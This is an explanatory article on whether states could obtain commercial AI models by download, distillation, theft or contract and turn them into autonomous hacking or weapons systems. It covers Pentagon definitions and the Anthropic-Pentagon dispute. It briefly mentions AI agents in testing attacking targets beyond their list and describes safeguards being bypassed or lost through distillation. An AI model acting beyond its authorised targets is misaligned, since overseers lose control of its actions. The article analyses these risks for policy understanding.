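# Could a government turn a commercial AI model into an autonomous hacking or weapons system?

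## What the scenario claims, and the terms needed to judge it

A commercial AI model is a general-purpose system that a company builds for ordinary customers and sells or releases. People use such models to draft letters, answer questions and write software. One popular fear is that a government will take one, remove its limits, connect it to hacking tools or weapons, and let it act alone. In the film version, the owners also lose control of the model.

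Parts of this scenario already happen. Governments buy commercial models, hackers working for states have used them in real intrusions, and armed forces have for decades fielded missiles that steer themselves onto a target. But the film version combines several separate claims. There is strong evidence that a state can get hold of a capable model, but less that such a model can run a weapon. The known cases of AI systems going beyond their instructions come mostly from AI companies' own testing.

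In early 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, declined to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February. Human Rights Watch, in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), called the decision a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That is a debatable inference about intentions. Officials who reject a supplier's limits want the freedom to put its model in such weapons, but this doesn't show that the model would be useful there.

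At least the start of the scenario is published American policy. In June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which he told the security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI to their own work. The Pentagon had already moved to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

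### The five steps

The scenario requires five things to happen: obtaining the model, changing what it will do, giving it tools, removing human approval, and losing control of it. Each can happen without the next.

A ministry can get access to a model by opening an account, signing a contract, downloading a published model or stealing an unpublished one. An account gives it only the model's answers, sent over the internet. The company keeps the model on machines it runs, so the ministry can't change the model without the company's help or permission.

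Changing a model can mean changing its willingness to do a task or its skill at it. In its June memorandum, the White House used "steerability" for the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. A state might get a model to stop refusing military requests and find that it still handles them badly. Even a willing and skilled model produces only text until someone connects it to other software or equipment.

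Tools supply that connection. A model that can run commands on a computer or steer a drone can do damage. The people who set it up can still keep it from acting alone by having the software wait for a person's approval before every serious action.

A system can act without a person approving each action and still be under control. For example, a ship's gun may shoot down incoming missiles faster than its crew could approve each shot, but the crew wants it to do that and can switch it off. Control is lost when the owners can no longer see what a system is doing or can no longer correct it, which is roughly the opposite of the memorandum's definition of "controllability". A software error, a jammed radio link or a situation that no tester thought of would be enough to cause this, without any scheming by the machine.

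An AI system can also overrun its task with all of its maker's safeguards switched on, if those safeguards are designed to detect the wrong thing. And a government can do serious harm without completing all five steps. If it obtains a model, gets the model to comply, gives it hacking tools and keeps an officer approving every intrusion, the government has a faster hacking unit. Even if the officer approved terrible things, the system would not be autonomous, so a rule against autonomous systems would not cover it.

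### What a commercial model consists of

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Engineers start with more or less random values and use enormous amounts of computing to adjust them until the model predicts the next piece of text well across a huge collection of writing. A later round of training, which takes far less computing, turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and keeps to the company's rules. The weights contain all of the model's abilities and habits, so anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model and alter it.

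Some companies publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, as they do with most frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model without asking permission. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on far fewer examples than its original training used, to change its behaviour or skills. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, but they can inspect the customer's examples and refuse the job.

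A model's weights do nothing between requests. A model appears to work continuously because of the software around it, called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model a task, carries out the command the model returns, sends back the result, and repeats until the task ends. It also keeps notes for the model, which has no memory between requests beyond what the software gives it. A model in a scaffold that carries out a task over many steps is called an agent.

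A scaffold is ordinary software, so a competent government programming team can write its own with only a normal account and no direct access to the model's weights. The scaffold sets which tools the model can use and where the loop stops to wait for a person, and these two settings largely determine how autonomous the system is. A company that controls its model completely may therefore have no control over either setting.

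What the company does have is a set of safeguards, in four layers:

- Refusal is the model's trained habit of declining certain requests. It sits in the weights.
- Classifiers are separate programs that screen what goes into and comes out of the model and block some of it. The company runs them on its own servers.
- Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests that seem harmless one at a time. It ends, if it works, with the company closing an account.
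- Usage rules are the terms that a customer accepts in a contract or licence.

When someone else holds the weights, the company loses its classifiers and account monitoring, because these run outside the model. It also loses the power to cut the customer off or replace a faulty version. The copy will still refuse some requests until the new holder trains that behavior away. Usage rules still formally apply, but they may have only some effect on an agency that answers to courts and very little on a foreign intelligence service that stole the weights.

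Many government deals fall between these two situations. A company may install its model on a government network, where the agency runs the computers and the contract sets who can see the traffic and which classifiers stay on. The White House memorandum now requires agencies to ensure, by contract clauses or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the forces depend on, or disable, degrade, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum does not mention classifiers by name, but on a strict reading, a company whose classifier blocks a request during an operation is preventing use, and government lawyers may well read it that way.

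### Autonomy as what a system does without asking

It is more useful to judge a system's autonomy by what it does without asking permission than by how intelligent it is, though people tend to equate the two in public debate. A crude sensor wired to a trigger has far more autonomy than a brilliant model that must get permission before every action.

The best-known official definition for weapons is American, and it follows that principle. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition doesn't mention AI, so a system with no learned component can qualify. A weapon whose operators can step in and stop it is still autonomous if it picks and attacks targets without waiting for their approval. The department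 calls this kind "operator-supervised".

The 2023 text changed the 2012 version's "a human operator" to "an operator", but, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, the department's glossary defines an operator as a person.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". The Department of Defense allows such a weapon to find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the chosen ones, time the shot and guide itself during the final approach, but the operator must choose the target or specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. If an operator sets a weapon to destroy any tank of a certain model it encounters, the weapon is selecting the targets and is therefore autonomous.

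The line between the two depends partly on how people use the weapon. Some homing missiles find their target only after launch. The department still counts them as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the intended target will be in view when the missile's seeker switches on. If a crew fires the same missile into a crowded area in the hope that it will find a target, the reasoning behind the classification no longer holds, even though the missile itself is unchanged.

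The directive does not cover a third category, decision support, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Decision support software sorts, summarises or recommends, and leaves any action to people. A good deal of military AI seems to be of this sort. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) lists identifying targets on the battlefield, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions among their tasks. Six of the 10 project officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, so software that only supports decisions is not necessarily harmless. The same program can also move from one category to another. Software that spots vehicles in drone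 footage is decision support when an analyst views the results on a screen, but it becomes part of a semi-autonomous weapon if someone builds it into one.

The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so a hacking agent is not an autonomous weapon system in the Pentagon's sense, however freely it acts, and is not subject to the directive's special reviews. Those reviews are an obstacle for weapons but do not ban them. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in the department's policy. The 2023 text requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

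The American wording binds only the United States, which is revising it. Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days from early June to update the directive, but the revision was still under way later in September, after the deadline had passed, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Romanian newspaper Adevărul in *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*. There was no agreed international definition when the Congressional Research Service (2026) reviewed the subject in March. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, thinks the Pentagon's terms need updating rather than replacing.

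The UN talks on such weapons have since made a little progress. In September, government experts included a characterization of lethal autonomous weapon systems in their final report (Human Rights Watch, *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). In November, states gave themselves two years to develop an instrument, but without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Until they agree on one, two governments can both promise never to build autonomous weapons but use the term for different systems.

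### Four cases, sorted

Four systems that news reports might all call "military AI" come out quite differently against the five steps.

| System | Model obtained? | Model changed? | Tools? | Human approval removed? | Control lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that summarises intelligence | Yes | Slightly, if at all | Reads files only | No | No |
| Drone that locks on to a target its operator chose | Often needs no commercial model | Not applicable, or yes | Steering and a warhead | Only for the final approach | No |
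| Hacking agent that must ask before each break-in | Yes | Probably | Hacking tools | No | No |
| Hacking agent that attacks something nobody named | Yes | Probably | Hacking tools | Yes, or the check failed | Depends on its orders |

The chatbot is a decision-support tool. It can contribute to a disaster, for example if its summary omits the only report identifying a building as a school, but a person would have to read the summary and act on it.

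The Pentagon's definitions matter most for the drone. Suppose an operator marks a truck on the video feed, jamming cuts the radio link, and the drone flies on and hits that truck. This is a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target and the software only homed in on it. Now suppose the truck drives under some trees and the drone attacks a similar truck nearby that nobody selected. If the designers meant the drone to do this, they built an autonomous weapon. If they didn't, it is a malfunction, and the result is an "unintended engagement", the directive's term for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets.

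How much control a person has over the hacking agent that must ask depends almost entirely on which actions need approval. If the agent asks only before entering a network, it acts without approval on everything it finds inside. If an officer receives hundreds of requests an hour and approves them all, the approval step is only a formality. But if a person reviews each target and can refuse, the agent is much closer to a semi-autonomous weapon than to the film version, even though the directive does not apply to it.

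An agent might attack a target nobody named for two reasons, which belong to different steps of the scenario. Its owners may have told it to find its own targets, in which case they removed human approval and the agent followed its instructions. Or they may have given it a list and it went beyond the list, as some companies' agents have done in testing, in which case control failed. The two attacks could look identical to the victim. An investigator would need to see the agent's instructions to tell them apart, and a state that ran the first kind of operation would have an obvious reason to describe it as the second.

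## Obtaining a model without the company's agreement

A government that wants a capable model without the company's agreement has four options. It can download a model whose weights have been published, buy access under false names, train its own model on another model's answers, or steal the weights. What it can do afterwards depends largely on whether it has a model's weights or only its answers.

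### Downloading an open-weight model

A ministry can download an open-weight model without giving a reason and run its copy on machines with no internet connection, so the developer learns nothing about how the ministry uses it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists private hosting among the benefits of open weights, along with the assurance that no supplier can change or retire the model, and an army would want both.

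Chinese military researchers took this route with an American model in 2024. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters on a June 2024 paper in which six researchers from three institutions described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built on Llama 2 13B, which Meta gives away. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). According to The Decoder, the team trained the model further on 100,000 records of military conversations. Llama 2 13B was small and already well behind the best models of its day, so ChatBIT is better evidence of the researchers' aims than of their abilities.

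Meta's licence for Llama excluded military use (SiliconANGLE, 2024), and Meta told Reuters that the PLA had no authorisation. The licence seems to have had no other effect. Meta could not switch the copy off, and the researchers worried so little about the breach that they named the model in a published paper. To enforce the terms, Meta would have had to sue a foreign army's research institute and then collect damages from it. Such terms probably do restrain companies with assets in the United States and a reputation to lose.

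Many of the strongest open models since then have had no such terms. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists models from several Chinese developers as "open weights (unrestricted)", including DeepSeek, Z.ai (the GLM models), Moonshot (several Kimi models) and Alibaba (a Qwen model). TechInformed reported that Moonshot attached a custom licence to its larger Kimi K3 in July 2026.

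The PLA has also turned to Chinese models. Cheung and Lau's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) cites military procurement documents that name DeepSeek. It also describes PLA experts who hoped to build DeepSeek into the whole chain of command, communications, intelligence and surveillance, though some PLA institutions remained sceptical. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Cheung and Lau had used, according to the version of its story in The Jerusalem Post. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published in April 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also cites PLA requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, the speech-technology company iFlytek and others.

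These records are good evidence of demand, but a tender doesn't show that a supplier delivered the system, that it worked or that anybody used it. Some of the obstacles involve trust rather than access. Recorded Future (2025), a security company that studied the PLA's use of generative AI in intelligence work, judged that the PLA probably worries about foreign agencies feeding its analysts convincing fakes.

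DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions, so its view of the military work is unknown. But because DeepSeek published the model's weights, neither the PLA nor any other army needs its agreement to use the model.

### How far the free models trail

The best models a government can download are a few months behind the best overall. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score, found in May 2026 that the strongest open-weight models had trailed the strongest closed ones by an average of four months since January. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download in April 2026, scored 151.6, about the same as the 150 scored by GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship from the previous August.

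AISI measured hacking skill separately in July. It gave two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short security problems and also tested them in simulated company networks. On the short problems, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a model almost seven months older, but AISI treated this as weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks. Overall, AISI put the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

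AISI cautioned that it had tested only hacking, so the result does not show how far open models trail at other tasks. It also declined to predict whether open models would soon repeat the large jump in hacking skill that it had seen in April from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By October the gap had not obviously narrowed further. Epoch AI, using different tests and a newer GLM model, put the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months in *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

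The general lag may also be larger than it looks. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers can't train towards, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month lag would then be closer to eight months. But the post also notes that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models and so exaggerate the gap.

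Even an eight-month delay is short for an army, which may take years to buy basic equipment such as trucks. The delay matters more in hacking, because defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and fix weaknesses before everyone else gets a comparable tool.

### The hardware to run one

The download is free, but the machine to run it is not. Take a model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), the size Epoch AI lists for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Alibaba sells that model only as a service, but open models of this scale exist. At 16 bits per number, a common format, the weights fill 2,000 gigabytes (GB). Engineers can round each number to 4 bits, with some loss of quality, and a byte is 8 bits:

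1,000,000,000,000 numbers × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 500,000,000,000 bytes, or 500 GB

All of this should sit in the fast memory attached to AI chips for the model to run at a reasonable speed. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each word. One of Alibaba's open models, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion weights at a time. But the weights in use change from word to word, so the rest must stay readily accessible.

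A good gaming graphics card has 24 or 32 GB of memory. A group of hobbyists would need 16 to 21 of these cards to hold the model's parameters, plus memory for the text it is working on, and would have to make the cards work together. A single data-centre server with eight chips of 141 GB each has 1,128 GB, which is more than enough, and costs less than a Tomahawk cruise missile. Kimi K3, which Moonshot describes as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to CyberScoop, would need about 1,400 GB if its parameters were rounded to the same degree, so it would take two servers. An army with thousands of users would need many copies of the model, which would cost more but would not stop it.

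A small group that can't afford the hardware for a large model can rent access from a hosting company, though the company could notice the work and stop it. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The group can also run a smaller, less capable model at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier models of a year earlier or less. The cost of hardware therefore leaves a small group further behind than a state, but it doesn't stop the group from using these models.

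The US government shows no sign of banning open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A recent break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, supported their case. Hugging Face investigated it with open-weight models because the safeguards on leading closed models had wrongly flagged its work as an attack. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the Trump administration also sided with the companies in July, while accusing Moonshot of copying an American model.

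### Buying access under false names

Companies that keep their weights private still sell access to the public, so a government can pose as an ordinary customer. Anthropic does not offer commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but resellers get around the rule. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and opened new ones as Anthropic closed the old ones.

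A government that uses the model through an account gets only the model's answers, and the company's classifiers stay on. It can still put those answers to serious use, as hackers did in a 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude accounts. But the company has a record of every request, which is a problem for an intelligence service. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. A company can also cut off access in the middle of an operation.

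It is hard to know from outside how quickly a company detects accounts used to copy its models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports Anthropic's claim that it banned tens of thousands of such accounts, often within two hours of a campaign's start. That claim covers only the campaigns Anthropic noticed, which were enormous and produced repetitive traffic that made them easier to detect. A small team sending a few hundred unremarkable requests a day would be much harder to detect, and the number of undetected accounts is unknown.

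Governments can also restrict sales of a model. According to Fortune (2026), the United States temporarily placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and reached the hacking abilities of Mythos, its underlying model. It also initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. A short list of approved customers is an obstacle to a foreign intelligence service, which can no longer get access just by using a false name. Such a list also costs the company most of its sales, which is presumably one reason these measures have been temporary.

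### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own products to make smaller and cheaper versions. A company can also distill a competitor's model, usually in breach of the competitor's terms of service.

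A developer that distills a model ends up with its own weights, which the teacher model's owner can neither monitor nor withdraw. The owner can interfere only while the questions are arriving. The student model learns only the skills that the questions covered, so it isn't a full copy of the teacher, and the developer still needs a decent model to start from and the computing power to train it. A November 2026 Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents on distillation. It concluded that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities but helps developers keep selected skills in cheaper systems.

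American companies and officials made a string of accusations in 2026. Anthropic began in February with three Chinese laboratories:

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main skills sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |

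Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest such campaign it had seen.

The US government has also accused Chinese companies of distillation. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber defence agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint warning, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale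 AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). At the end of that month OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, dismissed the September warning as groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, Chinese officials were slightly more receptive at a private meeting in July, saying they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

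The accusations are detailed and plausible, but outsiders can't check most of them. Nobody has independently published the server logs or account records, and the accusers compete with the companies they accuse. The defence that distillation is normal doesn't really answer the charge, which is about fake accounts and broken terms of service. But the accusers haven't shown how much the practice matters either. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. DeepSeek accounted for less than one per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, which seems too small a share to explain the company's reputation.

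Distillation may also be least useful to a state for copying hacking ability. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 on 41 real browser flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32.2 per cent against 76.2 for the leading US models, although it came much closer to them on general tests. The Decoder suggests that this is because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so few such answers would appear in any data Moonshot collected. If so, classifiers also limit what others can copy through distillation. The evidence for this is thin, though. The testers had switched off the US models' classifiers to measure their full ability, and other Chinese models also lag at hacking, so K3's weakness needs no special explanation.

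K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. Anthropic had predicted in February that distilled models would probably lose the original model's safeguards. If Moonshot did use distillation to make K3, the model fits that prediction.

Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had cut the data that copyists collect by around 90 to 99 per cent, according to IBTimes UK. Unnamed sources in the same report said that the Chinese laboratories had then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the laboratories considered less well defended. DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI had not confirmed this, but it would be the obvious move. One company's defences protect everyone only if its competitors have similar ones.

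All of the accused are companies, and none of this evidence shows that an army or spy agency ordered the copying. The military connection is that DeepSeek publishes its weights and PLA offices then ask suppliers for systems that use them. A government can therefore benefit from whatever the copying achieved without doing any copying itself.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights of a closed frontier model gets nearly everything the company has, except later versions and the company's engineers. The company may not know that a copy exists.

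RAND, an American research organisation, published a five-level scale in 2024 for how well a company protects its model weights. A company at level one can stop amateurs. A company at level three should be able to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, at level four the routine operations of the most capable states, and at level five those states' top-priority operations. A state that regards a model as a strategic asset would presumably mount a top-priority operation to obtain it.

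The leading companies are not close to that. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and the assessments are not public, but the companies' replies don't contradict them. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment, and OpenAI said that it used several layers of protection. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the same report. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official, said that level three is well below what a company would need against a state like China.

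The report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. That is mildly reassuring at best, since a skilled theft would leave none. Copying out a model's hundreds of gigabytes takes time, so a company that limits how much data can leave its machines has a chance of noticing. Stricter measures, such as giving fewer employees access to sensitive material, slow down research, which is a disadvantage for companies competing to release the next model.

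A government considering theft must also weigh the risk against the option of waiting for a free open model. If open models continue to trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, stealing a frontier model would give the government comparable capabilities only about that much sooner. That lead would hardly justify the theft for most military office work, but it might for hacking, particularly after a jump like the one in April 2026, when the best closed models could do things that no open model had yet matched.

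## Obtaining a model by contract, and the limits companies set

A government on good terms with an AI company can buy its model openly, without using false names or theft. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which makes the Grok models. Unlike a download, a contract can provide versions adapted to government work, help from the company's engineers, and new models as they come out. The company also sets conditions, and in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over two of Anthropic's.

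### What the Pentagon bought

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the news site obtained by suing the government. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for tasks ranging from combat and intelligence to logistics. They also agreed to brief officials on their current and likely future models, run seminars and simulated crises, and forecast the risks of their own products. In return, they could receive test data and briefings on military missions and plans.

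Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, pointed out that all four contracts, Anthropic's included, listed "autonomous systems" among the areas of work. She thought this cast doubt on the limits the companies claim to have set. The phrase is broad, though, and could cover an unarmed supply drone.

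Under these contracts, the four companies could earn at most $800 million in total, less than 0.1 per cent of the Pentagon's yearly budget of nearly a trillion dollars. Losing such a contract would not in itself ruin any of them.

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had access to Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

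The Pentagon uses commercial models on its classified networks and on GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that suppliers and the way they install their models differ between workspaces. One official complained that staff on GenAI.mil could not build agents, connect the model to their inboxes or reach it from their own software. With a private Claude account at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Pentagon trainers were teaching sailors to build agents in July, so access may vary between offices. Still, a ministry can have a frontier model under contract and give most of its staff little more than a chat window.

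### Who controls a model after delivery

Claude Gov has weaker safeguards than ordinary Claude. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors and has no further role in the installation.

The California court found that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a Claude model once the Pentagon has installed it. The model also doesn't change by itself, and it can't be patched like ordinary software. To correct it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before the Pentagon approves it. These findings rest on statements by two Anthropic executives, who had an interest in the outcome. But the government had the systems and a strong reason to contradict the executives, and it offered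 no evidence against their statements.

According to The Intercept, Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he replied that he did not know. That is believable, given how little Anthropic can see of the military's use of its tools.

Restrictions in the ordinary version can hinder government work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Claude Gov would have had fewer restrictions from the start.

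OpenAI made a different arrangement when it agreed, at the end of February 2026, to put its models on classified networks. According to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's new name for itself, the company keeps the model in the cloud, runs and updates its own classifiers, and has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances involved in the work. OpenAI says this lets it check for itself whether anyone has crossed its limits.

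| Arrangement | Who runs the classifiers? | Who sees the usage? | Who can update or withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial account | The company | The company | The company |
| Claude Gov on Pentagon systems | No classifier can block requests | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic offers new versions; the Pentagon decides whether to install them |
| OpenAI on classified networks | OpenAI | OpenAI, at least in part, by its own account | OpenAI updates its classifiers and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it |
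| Google and xAI on classified networks | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Outsiders can check little of what OpenAI claims about its arrangement. The Intercept obtained the contract amendment of 27 February, which allows the company's engineers to work inside military commands, but the government had blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight". The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release their contracts for classified networks, which might include one.

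OpenAI's control is also in tension with President Trump's June memorandum, which is meant to stop suppliers from changing or disabling such systems without approval. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety software. If the Pentagon has applied the memorandum to this contract, OpenAI now has less discretion than its February announcement suggests.

### How the dispute began

For about two years the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude and did not treat the company's limits on its use as a problem. The usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive hacking. It always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after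 18 months of vetting.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. From December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

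Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic staff on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the government powers over private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

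The two threats contradict each other, as the California court later observed, since the first would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second would treat it as essential. Hegseth chose the first, so the courts never had to decide whether the Defense Production Act can force a company to give up its terms of use. That question is still open for other AI companies. If the act can do this, an American company can't keep its model from its own government by refusing to sell.

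Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and prohibited military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The amendment to OpenAI's contract is also dated 27 February.

On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal under two laws. The Treasury, the State Department, the nuclear regulator and other agencies had already begun cutting Anthropic off. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they lasted, would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, far more than the Pentagon contract was worth. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael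 wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

### The case on each side

The government's argument is mainly about authority. Hegseth wrote that unelected technology executives were trying to seize a veto over military operations, which belong to the president and the voters. In a memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he was referring to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the two limits.

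An officer would have good reason to dislike that offer, because a commander who has built a plan around a tool can't stop to call the company, and the company's staff are unelected. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with another software supplier, had questioned a use of Claude during a military operation. It is not clear whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task or objected to the task itself. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection, and the company took no action to stop the use.

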